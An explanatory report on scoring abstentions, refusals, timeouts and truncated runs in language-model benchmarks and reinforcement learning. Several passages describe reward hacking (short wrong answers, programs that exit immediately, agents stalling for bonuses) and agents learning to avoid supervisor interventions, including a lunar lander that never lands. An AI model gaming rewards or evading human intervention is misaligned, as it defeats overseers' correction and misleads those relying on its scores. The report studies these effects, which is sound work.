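# How rewards and benchmarks score abstentions, refusals, timeouts and unfinished runs

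## The ways a run can end and what a score of zero means

AI developers train and test their systems by scoring their attempts at many tasks. Scoring is easy when an attempt ends in an answer that is plainly right or wrong, but many don't. The system may reply "I don't know", decline the request on safety grounds, or stop halfway. It may also reach a limit on length or time, or the computer it is running on may crash. Developers still have to score these attempts or exclude them. That choice affects what a system learns from its scores and how it ranks on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare systems.

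Suppose a language model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, answering earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 points on average, so the model should abstain. "I don't know" scores 0 in both cases, and the better choice changes only because the score for a wrong answer does.

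### What ended the run

A run is one attempt at a task, and its ending is the way it stops. Some runs consist of a single reply. In others, a model acts as an agent, working through the task in many steps by calling tools and reading the results.

| Ending | Cause | What a scorer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong answer | The system finished | An output to check against a key or a set of tests |
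| Abstention | The system declined because it did not know | Words such as "I don't know", or a special option if the test offers one |
| Refusal | The system, or a filter in front of it, declined on grounds of policy or safety | A refusal or filter code, or phrases such as "I cannot" |
| Early exit | An agent stopped by its own choice with required work still open | A normal stop, with work missing |
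| Truncation | A limit on tokens (words or pieces of words), turns or time | A limit code, a run time close to the limit, an action broken off midway |
| Infrastructure failure | A crashed test environment, a lost connection | An error message, if the fault left one |

Much of the right-hand column comes from codes that model providers attach to each response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a natural end, a token limit, a refusal and a full context window (the most text a model can handle at once). Anthropic reports errors separately. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* has codes for guardrails and content filters, so a scorer can tell a reply blocked by either one from a reply the model finished.

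A stop code does not always show whether an agent finished its task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that received a research task, wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ended its run after four turns and about 65 seconds. It ran no experiment and received a reward of 0, but its stop code was the ordinary one for a natural end, the same code a finished project would have received. A scorer therefore needs the task's requirements to recognise an early exit. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions are met, and it uses a judging function to compare the agent's last output with those conditions.

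Timeouts (truncations by a limit on elapsed time) are easier to identify, but their cause is harder to assign. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) looks for a timeout error, a run time within about 5% of the limit, or a last message that breaks off in the middle of an action. It also warns that a timed-out run may contain a wrong partial answer, in which case both labels apply. *KISS* (2026), which tests agents on Earth-science simulations, classes a timeout as an infrastructure constraint, along with lost connections, if the agent was still working when its 60 minutes ran out. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, treats timeouts as the agent's own outcome and filters out only the other breakdowns. Either can be right in a given case, since a run can be slow because the agent wasted time or because a server was slow. Inspect, a testing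 framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), partly addresses this problem. According to UK AISI's *inspect ai.util* page, testers can limit working time, which is elapsed time minus waits such as those caused by a provider's cap on requests.

The mix of endings also varies a lot between agents. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate a computer through its screen, sorts 71 failed runs of a strong agent. Sixty-four ended with the agent claiming the job was complete, and six ran out of steps. A provider's content filter stopped the remaining run because the task's screen showed a plaintext password and some alarming test text, but *CURA* still counts that run against the agent. A much weaker agent hit the cap of 100 steps in 147 runs, 15 of which still passed. A rule for scoring truncated runs could therefore change the weak agent's score a good deal but would hardly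 affect the strong agent's.

### One word for several behaviours

Papers define "abstention" differently. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing to answer a query, and counts hedged and self-contradictory replies as partial cases. A model may abstain because nobody could answer the query, because it is not confident enough, or because answering would conflict with human values. The last ground covers every safety refusal. The automated judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts a reply that points out a flaw in the question as an abstention. For agents, the word can mean not acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes eight situations that call for it. Some are visible before the run starts, and others only during it, such as when the only tool that could complete the job always returns an error.

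Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes four things called abstention and proposes that capability tests score only declining to answer because confidence is too low. He argues that including safety refusals would confound the measurement. This seems right, because whether "I don't know" was a good reply depends on how likely an answer was to be correct, while whether a refusal was good depends on the request. A model may refuse a question it could have answered perfectly. This report therefore uses "abstention" for declining because of a lack of knowledge and "refusal" for declining for policy or safety reasons.

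### Four things to do with such an ending

A designer can count the run as a failure, give that kind of ending its own fixed score, grade the partial work, estimate what the rest of the run would have scored, or exclude the run.

A run that ends without an answer usually counts as a failure by default. UK AISI's standard scorers in Inspect give an empty reply the same 0 as a wrong answer, though they record a separate reason for it. Runs that hit a limit still get a score, which is nearly always "incorrect", according to UK AISI's *setting limits* page.

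In the second half of the opening example, "I don't know" had a fixed value of its own, 0, while an error scored −1. The designer picks this value in advance, and it does not depend on how far the run got.

Grading the partial work takes more effort and can change results. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, the checker examines whatever state a timed-out agent left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass because the agent had finished the task but not yet stopped. NVIDIA's evaluator also runs its checker on the partial workspace after a timeout. When there is nothing to grade yet, a designer can instead estimate the run's continuation value, the reward it could have been expected to earn from the point where it stopped.

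A run can also be dropped from the score. Inspect lets a scorer mark a result as unscored, and UK AISI's *custom scorers* page confirms that Inspect's averages then exclude it. The effect can be large. *Benchmarks as Software* filters out roughly 27% of all trials as infrastructure failures. If 27 of 100 trials are dropped and an agent passes half of the other 73, it scores 50%, but it would score 36.5% if the dropped trials counted as failures. Dropping them is fair if infrastructure failures occur at random, but they may not. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* page similarly warns that if a bug in the agent shows up only on certain inputs, retrying the errors gives those inputs extra chances to succeed.

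A setting can change how the same event is scored. When a content filter stops a run, Inspect by default scores whatever the agent had produced. A user can choose to treat the stop as an error instead, and then the run normally gets no score.

### Rewards, and the training that uses them

In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, reward what it did, and adjust it so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. When the system is a language model, the model is the policy. An episode is one run from start to end. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

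*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a reply to a single prompt as a one-step episode with one reward, whereas an agent's episode runs over many steps. An episode with many steps can still have only one reward, as in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), where the agent is rewarded only when the interaction ends.

The reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks the output. A verifier for mathematics might compare final answers, and one for code might run tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for training on such checks. Its rule gives a fixed positive reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer, an honest "I don't know" and a solution that hit the token limit one line from the end all get 0. *Adaptive Ability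 Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that gives a negative reward for everything that is not correct. This has the same effect on what the model learns as giving 0, because of how training uses the numbers.

The standard example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a plain account of it. The model answers the same prompt G times, and the verifier gives the answers rewards R₁ to R_G. With μ as the mean of these rewards and σ as their standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ), the advantage of answer i is

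$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops the division and uses

$$A_i = R_i - \mu$$

Suppose that of eight answers to one prompt, two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The advantages without the division are as follows.

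| Scores for right / wrong / "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |
| 2 / 0 / 1 | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |

In the top row, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as an error. In the middle row, "I don't know" still scores 0, but training now encourages it. The bottom row adds 1 to every score in the middle row, which doesn't change the effect on training because the mean subtracted from each score also rises by 1.

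This does not depend on GRPO. If each run receives exactly one reward, adding a constant c to all scores raises every policy's average reward by c, so the best policy stays the best. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank either. (In GRPO the division by σ cancels the multiplication; in Dr. GRPO the multiplication only changes the size of the training steps.) A score of zero therefore has meaning only relative to the scores for wrong and right answers. Ravikumar makes the same point about rankings. If abstaining scores no worse than an error and less than a right answer, one can rescale the three scores to 1 for right, 0 for wrong and a number that is at least 0 and below 1 for abstaining. The scores 1, −1 and 0 put that number at one half, so a system should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. Adding a constant can change which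 policy is best when reward arrives at every step, because a longer run collects the constant more times. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) points out that a large enough constant can make it best to end as fast as possible or to avoid ending.

Dividing by σ can turn a small bonus for abstaining into a strong incentive. Suppose seven of eight answers are wrong and score 0, and the eighth is "I don't know" and scores 0.1. The abstention's advantage is about 0.09 without the division and about 2.65 with it. By the formula, it would also be 2.65 for a bonus of 0.001, since σ shrinks along with the bonus. A designer who gives abstention a token score to nudge the model slightly may therefore be pushing hard on every question where the group contains no right answer. Such groups are common on difficult questions. A model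 that succeeds 5% of the time gets all eight attempts wrong about two times in three. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups, all right or all wrong, at 44% for groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems. Under plain right-or-wrong scoring, the model learns nothing from these groups because every advantage is zero. Once "I don't know" scores a little above an error, any group that mixes wrong answers with an abstention and has no right answer trains the model to abstain.

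When developers add a second reward to the verifier's, the total reward must also have the right gaps between outcomes. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models with one point for a correct answer and another for a short one. A long correct solution then earned as much as a short wrong guess, and the guess was far easier to produce. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a model trained this way gave a bare, wrong answer of eight tokens. The same model trained on correctness alone took 205 tokens and got it right. When the second reward was for fast programs, models learned to write programs that exit immediately and solve nothing.

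### Training rewards and benchmark scores

A training reward changes the system directly, through the advantage. A benchmark score has an effect only through the people who read the results and decide which version to release or what to train for next. Ravikumar distinguishes between these two levels and a third, the decisions that companies make about a product in use.

Training rewards and benchmark scores can still both discourage abstaining. On MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question, blind guessing earns an average of 0.25 points per question and declining earns 0. Declining also earns 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers use GSM8K problems for both training and testing, so the two are directly linked there. Elsewhere the link is looser, and a developer can train a model to abstain however leaderboards score abstentions, at the risk of a lower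 rank.

Applying a new scoring rule to answers that models have already given may change their ranking, but it cannot show how the models would have behaved after training on that rule. Leaving a run out of a benchmark reduces the number of runs in the average, which can raise or lower the published score. In training, leaving a run out is called masking. The run is then neither reinforced nor discouraged, so it does not help correct whatever habit led to that ending.

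## Endings in step-by-step reinforcement learning

A simulated robot or game-playing agent often receives a reward at every step, not just at the end. Ending a run then has a value even if nobody assigns it one, because the agent stops collecting rewards or incurring penalties. The size of this effect depends on how the training program treats the time after the last step.

### What follows the last step

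The state is the agent's situation at a given step. With a discount factor γ (usually a little under 1) that shrinks a reward once for each step of delay, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+1+k}$$

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on.

This sum has infinitely many terms, but episodes end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual solution. Researchers treat a finished episode as entering an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every reward is 0. The rewards after any ending therefore total 0, whether or not the designer considered that value.

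Many algorithms don't wait for the whole return before learning. After each step they move their estimate of the current state's value towards a target, which they build from the reward r just received and the estimated value V̂ of the next state s′. Using one estimate to improve another like this is known as bootstrapping. The target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma \hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including after a truncation} \end{cases}$$

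The agent can collect no more rewards after a termination, so the target is just r. After a truncation, the agent could have continued, so the target also includes the second term, which estimates the rewards it would have collected.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, could continue forever, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a time limit cuts the episode off, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the cut-off as a termination uses a target of 1 instead.

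The learner averages this wrong target with many correct ones. If all states look alike to the agent and every episode lasts T steps, one target in T is wrong, and the estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V. That gives about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps, 67 for 200 steps and 34 for 50 steps, although the true value is always 100. The error might do little harm if it lowered every state's value equally, but it depends on where the agent is when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues point out that the episode appears to have a 1/T chance of ending in the starting state if the agent stays there throughout, and no chance if the agent always moves away.

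### Time limits inside and outside the task

Pardo and colleagues recommend treating a time limit differently depending on whether it is part of the task. It is in chess, where a player whose clock runs out loses. But a researcher might reset a walking robot every 1,000 steps to give it varied practice, while still wanting it to be able to walk for longer. That limit isn't part of the task.

If the time limit is part of the task, running out of time is a termination and r is the right target, but the agent needs to see how much time remains. Their smallest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to the second for 1 point. It can't leave the second state, and it loses 1 point at every later step there. The best plan is to stay until the final step and then jump. An agent that can't see the remaining time can't learn this plan, and the best it can do is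 never jump.

They then added the remaining time to the input of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm) on 19 simulated control tasks, which significantly improved its performance and stability. Without this input and with no discounting, PPO often diverged. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain some extra distance, though it would fall if the episode continued.

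For tasks without a natural time limit, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" proposes partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps the term γV̂(s′) when only the time limit has stopped the run. The paper compares agents on a small grid where one corner gives 50 points and another gives 20. Each move loses 1 point, standing still loses nothing, and episodes last three steps. An agent that observes the remaining time goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learns to head for the 50-point goal. The standard agent, with neither change, always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't reach it in time, which is wrong for both the three-step task and the unlimited one.

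Partial-episode bootstrapping can greatly improve performance in larger tasks. A Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a task of pushing a cube to a series of targets, training episodes lasted 50 steps and tests lasted 1,000, and the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than standard PPO. Bootstrapping also helped with experience replay, in which a learner trains repeatedly on stored past steps. In one grid task, a larger store made the standard learner much worse, but the store's size hardly mattered when the learner bootstrapped at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues explain that timeouts occur in different places as the agent's behaviour changes, so old records that treat them as real endings become misleading.

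*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) repeated the test on simulated walkers with another algorithm, TD3, and also found significant improvements. The gains were clearest for the two bodies that reached the time limit most easily, which fits the explanation.

The mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because it does little damage when agents rarely reach the time limit, when something they observe, such as the distance covered, reveals the time, or when heavy discounting makes the distant future unimportant. The damage can also grow as agents improve. In some of the control tasks, standard PPO at first kept up with the version that could observe the time, then levelled off because better agents survive longer and reach the limit more often.

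Bootstrapping depends on the value estimate it inserts being reliable. If short episodes always start from the same place, the agent may never visit the states whose values must be estimated, so Pardo and colleagues advise varying the starting states. GRPO, the method from the previous section, keeps no value estimates, so it has nothing to bootstrap from when a limit cuts off a run.

OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, did not clearly separate the two kinds of ending, according to Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) in *Gymnasium*. Gymnasium, its maintained successor, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached, from truncation, which means that time ran out. An algorithm uses 0 for future reward after termination, but after truncation it uses its estimate of future reward from the final state.

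The choice between termination and truncation changes what the agent learns to do. Towers and colleagues describe a car that must finish several laps as quickly as possible. If the last lap ends in termination, the agent may cross the line so fast that it would crash moments later, because the episode ends before the crash. If it ends in truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower over the laps that count.

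### Stalling and quitting

Since an ending is worth 0, the sign of the step rewards determines whether the agent favors ending. Take an agent that earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99 and can finish its task at any moment for a bonus of B. Stalling forever is worth 100 points, so the agent should finish only if B is above 100. Suppose instead that the agent loses 1 point per step and needs 50 more steps to finish, with the bonus on the last one. The penalties total about 39.5 points after discounting, and the bonus is discounted too, so if the agent can quit at once for 0, it should continue only if B is above about 65. A smaller bonus makes quitting the best policy, even though the designer meant the step penalty only to encourage speed.

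Hopper's reward includes a bonus for staying alive. When Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on it without a clock or discounting, the agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. Reda and colleagues varied a similar bonus for a simulated two-legged walker. With a bonus of 5 per step, the walker balanced but never stepped forward, and with no bonus it fell forward instead of learning to walk. A bonus of 1 worked best, even though the test score excluded it.

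The problem is harder to spot in imitation learning, because the training program produces the step rewards. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator network estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert's demonstrations rather than from the agent. The agent gets a higher reward for actions that look like the expert's. One common reward formula is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. A developer who chooses between them is in effect also choosing whether to reward longer episodes.

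Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) show in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* how the positive formula can give a worse imitation more reward. Their expert moves from a first state to a second and then to a goal. An agent can instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the first move before going to the goal. With their reward values and γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06.

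They also tried a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave D = 0.5 for every action, so each step earned the same positive reward. On Hopper, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations, and it outperformed behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A respectable score on such a task may therefore show only that the agent was rewarded for staying upright.

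*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests that isolate this bias. In both, an agent can move between two states until a ten-step limit, or end the episode early by entering a third state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the reverse. Another method, which learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviour segments, varied between expert and random performance across training runs because its code compared segments of equal length and ignored whether they led to an early end. All segments therefore looked equally good, and the agent kept its random initial rewards.

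Kostrikov and colleagues fix the problem by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the absorbing state. Ending an episode can then earn a positive reward if expert episodes end quickly, or a negative one if the expert avoids endings. In tests with a simulated robot arm and 600 human demonstrations, the positive formula failed completely without this change, while their method learned the tasks quickly.

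A single learned value for all endings may not be enough when a task can end in success or failure. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested this on five small grid worlds in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Empty and DoorKey end only at the goal. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, even if the agent has skipped the red one, and DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. They recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative. The table gives the share of 60 test runs in which the agent completed the task.

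| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| "Neutral" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The always-positive agents ran every episode to the time limit. The learned absorbing-state reward did badly on GoToDoor, where an agent that opens the wrong door enters the same absorbing state as one that opens the right door. However, Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the result is weaker evidence against the original method. The neutral reward did better than the always-negative one on GoToDoor by only about two runs in 60.

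Rewards that can be positive or negative don't make ending an episode neutral, because that depends on what the rest of the run would have earned. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined the same formula in an earlier method and found that it could make agents end episodes early. At the start of training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so D is low, most rewards are negative, and the agent can do better by stopping. The argument by Jena and colleagues assumes a perfect discriminator and compares the expert's path with routes that copy nearly all of it, so it doesn't cover an agent that can't yet imitate the expert. Both findings can be right, because a push towards ending does less harm in the grids, where the expert wants to finish quickly, than it does to a walker that has to stay on its feet.

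### Shifting every reward

In the previous section, adding 1 to every score changed nothing, because each run collected the extra point exactly once. With step rewards, a run collects the extra point at every step until it ends. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that this can have drastic effects for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal general agent that no computer could run exactly.

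AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, and these may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. They prove that an agent with such a model behaves exactly as if death were an absorbing state with a reward of 0, even though the model doesn't specify that reward.

Their two main results concern a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If no reward is negative, and at least one available action has a value other than 0, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

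For example, a life that earns 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 is worth 50, and death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the value of that life to −50 but leaves death at 0, so death becomes the better outcome. The order reverses only because the shift leaves out death. If the designer makes death an explicit state that also receives −1 per step, death is worth −100 and living is again better by 50 points.

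Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could act as a safety device, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became more dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk. Their proofs cover only certain and immediate death, and an agent that learns by trial and error may not find the best policy. Developers can still easily make the underlying mistake in ordinary training code if they shift or rescale the step rewards and leave the value after an ending at 0.

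An agent that has to learn how dangerous its world is can underestimate the danger because it never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it follows falls towards 0, however risky the path is. Ordinary training avoids this problem because a program outside the agent records each ending and starts a new episode.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding the ending

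If the only reward comes at a distant goal, an agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward for progress. In the standard method they give each state s a potential Φ(s), which is higher for more promising states, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of n steps nearly all of these terms cancel. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, give the result, in which G is the original return and G′ the shaped one:

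$$G' = G + \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't influence the starting term, so that term doesn't affect which policy is best. The other term depends on where and when the episode ends. An agent that ends its run in a promising state keeps that state's bonus, even if it never reaches the goal.

Giving every ending the same potential solves this only without discounting. Suppose each ending has a potential of 10 and γ is 0.99. Ending after 10 steps adds about 9.0 points, but ending after 100 steps adds only 3.7, so the agent gains by stopping early. A negative potential would reward delay. With discounting and episodes of varying length, the final potential therefore has to be 0, a solution Cipollone and colleagues credit to Grzes (2017). Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also requires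 the potential to stay fixed during training.

When the final potential is set to 0 in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, a run that almost reached it and a run that made no progress have the same return, so the agent can't learn from the difference. Cipollone and colleagues instead keep the final potential and use two learners. The first trains on the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, so that it explores promising areas. The second trains on the original rewards from the same experience and supplies the final policy. They prove that the second learner still converges to the best policy.

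When a run ends only because of an outside limit, bootstrapping also removes the problem. Under the shaped rewards, the last state's value is its original value minus its potential. When the program adds this discounted value to the target, the subtracted potential cancels the γΦ(s′) in the final shaping reward. The designer then needs to set the potential to 0 only at true terminations.

### Interventions as endings

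A supervisor who presses an emergency stop also ends the run, and an agent can learn unhelpful ways to avoid this. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied the problem in simulation, with software acting as the human supervisor. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it came down too fast near the ground. One learning method used only the interventions, with a reward of −1 for each and 0 for every other step. The lander learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor didn't intervene, but the lander never landed.

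Pronovost and colleagues explain that many policies can avoid interventions. If the supervisor intervened whenever the agent departed from the expert's choice, only the expert's policy would avoid every intervention. If the supervisor objects to just one dangerous action in one state, many policies will avoid intervention, and most of them may be useless. The researchers therefore also penalise the agent for moving away from an earlier policy that already contains some knowledge of the task. With this added penalty, the lander avoided interventions and landed.

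The lander's penalty for interventions was explicit, but the target rule can create one by accident. Return to the agent that earns 1 point per step at γ = 0.99, and suppose an intervention carries no penalty of its own. If the program records the intervention as a termination, the target at that step is 1 and not 100. Being stopped therefore costs the agent 99 points of future reward, and training pushes it away from whatever led to the stop. Recording the intervention as a truncation brings the target back to 100 and takes away that reason to avoid the supervisor. (Developers can also train agents not to care when a run ends, a method that "What a neutral score would be" covers.)

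Truncation has a drawback here too, because the agent may learn little from the stop. Its estimate for the state in which the supervisor stepped in should be low if a crash was coming, but the estimate could be too high if the agent has seen few crashes because the supervisor kept preventing them. A designer who wants the agent to treat an intervention as a sign of bad behaviour can record it as a truncation and add a penalty of a chosen size. Without an explicit penalty, the size of any penalty depends on the step rewards and the discount factor, which the designer probably chose for other reasons.

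## Reasoning cut off at the token limit

A language model trained with GRPO on mathematics or code usually gets one reward per response, based on its final answer. It may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and it can reach the token limit before it answers. GRPO has no value estimate to use in place of the missing reward, so the developer has to decide what reward to give the unfinished response.

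### Why there is nothing to check

A verifier for mathematics looks for the final answer in an agreed place, often a box, and ignores the reasoning before it. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) scores an empty box 0, the same as a wrong answer. *PAEC* (2026) notes that the verifier can't reward a truncated response even if its partial reasoning was useful.

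A response can lack an answer without having reached the token limit. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines models that lose their reasoning format during fine-tuning. In one test on GSM8K, 78.9% of a model's responses ended inside the reasoning because the model produced its end-of-text token too early, and none of them had reached the limit. A developer who excuses every response without an answer would also excuse these, so checking the stop code is a safer way to identify responses cut off at the limit.

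Truncation is common when the limit is tight. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a limit of 8K (about 8,000) tokens, and about 40% of its responses hit the limit at the start of training. Truncation also occurs in testing. In *Same question, different history* (2026), models had a fixed output budget, and glm-5.1 completed its answer in only about 23% of cases. The researchers raised this to about 95% by turning off the model's internal deliberation, but this meant they were testing the model without reasoning.

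Some truncated responses are a few lines from a right answer, while others are repeating one sentence and would never stop. The proportion of each probably depends on the limit. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) raised an evaluation limit from 32K to 64K tokens and found similar truncation rates, so most responses that ran past 32K also ran past 64K. Allowing those responses another 32K tokens therefore gained little.

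### Scoring truncation as an error or worse

Suppose a model gives eight responses to one prompt: three right, two wrong and three truncated. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The table shows the advantages under four treatments of the truncated responses, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of truncated responses | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
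| Score −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mask, and remove from the group average | +0.4 | −0.6 | no update |
| Mask, but keep in the group average as 0 | +0.625 | −0.375 | no update |

With a score of 0, running out of tokens is exactly as bad as being wrong. He and colleagues show what this rewards by splitting the model's expected score on a prompt into two factors:

$$\text{expected score} = p_{\text{finished}} \times r_{\text{finished}}$$

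If unfinished responses score zero, the expected score is p × r, where p is the share of responses that finish and r is the accuracy of those that do. If 60% finish and half of these are right, the expected score is 0.30. If 90% finish and only 40% of these are right, it rises to 0.36. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less, even if its finished answers are less accurate.

The Skywork training followed this pattern. In the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose, mainly because far fewer responses hit the limit, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Guessing may explain part of the fall, since even a guess that is probably wrong earns more reward on average than a response that is cut off. Some of it may also have come from responses to hard problems, which used to hit the limit but now finished and counted in the average.

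Training that favoured shorter responses did little lasting harm here. After training with an 8K-token limit, the model's average response on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for high-school students, fell from about 12.5K to 5.4K tokens, but its accuracy when tested with a 32K limit stayed about the same. When He and colleagues later raised the training limit, response length and accuracy both increased.

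Some developers score a truncated output below a wrong answer. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives truncated outputs −1 because about 10% of its model's outputs repeated themselves excessively. In the group above, this lowers the average reward to 0, so training no longer discourages wrong answers. With two right answers, three wrong and three truncated, the average would be −0.125 and each wrong answer would have an advantage of +0.125, so training would make wrong answers more likely. Tan and colleagues prevent this by capping the advantage of a wrong answer at 0 and keeping that of a right answer positive.

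*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a 32-billion-parameter model, introduces a penalty that grows as the limit approaches. This "soft overlong punishment" for a response y of length |y| is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

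The limit (L_max) is 20,480 tokens, and the penalty applies over the last 4,096 (L_cache). A response of up to 16,384 tokens loses nothing, one of 18,432 loses half a point, and one that reaches the limit loses a full point. The program subtracts the penalty from the correctness score, which in *DAPO* is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

Before the length penalty, a right answer scores two points more than a wrong one, so a right answer that finishes just before the limit scores about 0, still a full point more than a quick wrong answer. If wrong answers scored 0, the two would tie. Once the model is past 16,384 tokens, another 1,000 lower the reward by about 0.24 points, so continuing to reason raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 12 percentage points.

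In *DAPO*'s experiments on AIME 2024, masking truncated responses raised the score from 30% to 36%, and later adding the soft punishment raised it from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their changes one after another, so these gains may depend on the order.

### How length weakens the penalty

The effect of a penalty also depends on how the loss, the quantity that training minimises, averages over tokens. GRPO's loss averages within each response and then across responses, so each token has a weight of A/|y|, the advantage divided by the response's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.375, and one is 500 tokens long and the other 8,000, each token of the longer one is discouraged a sixteenth as much. Among right answers, the shorter ones get more encouragement per token. Dr. GRPO, proposed by the researchers who identified this bias towards short right answers and long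 wrong ones, drops the division by length.

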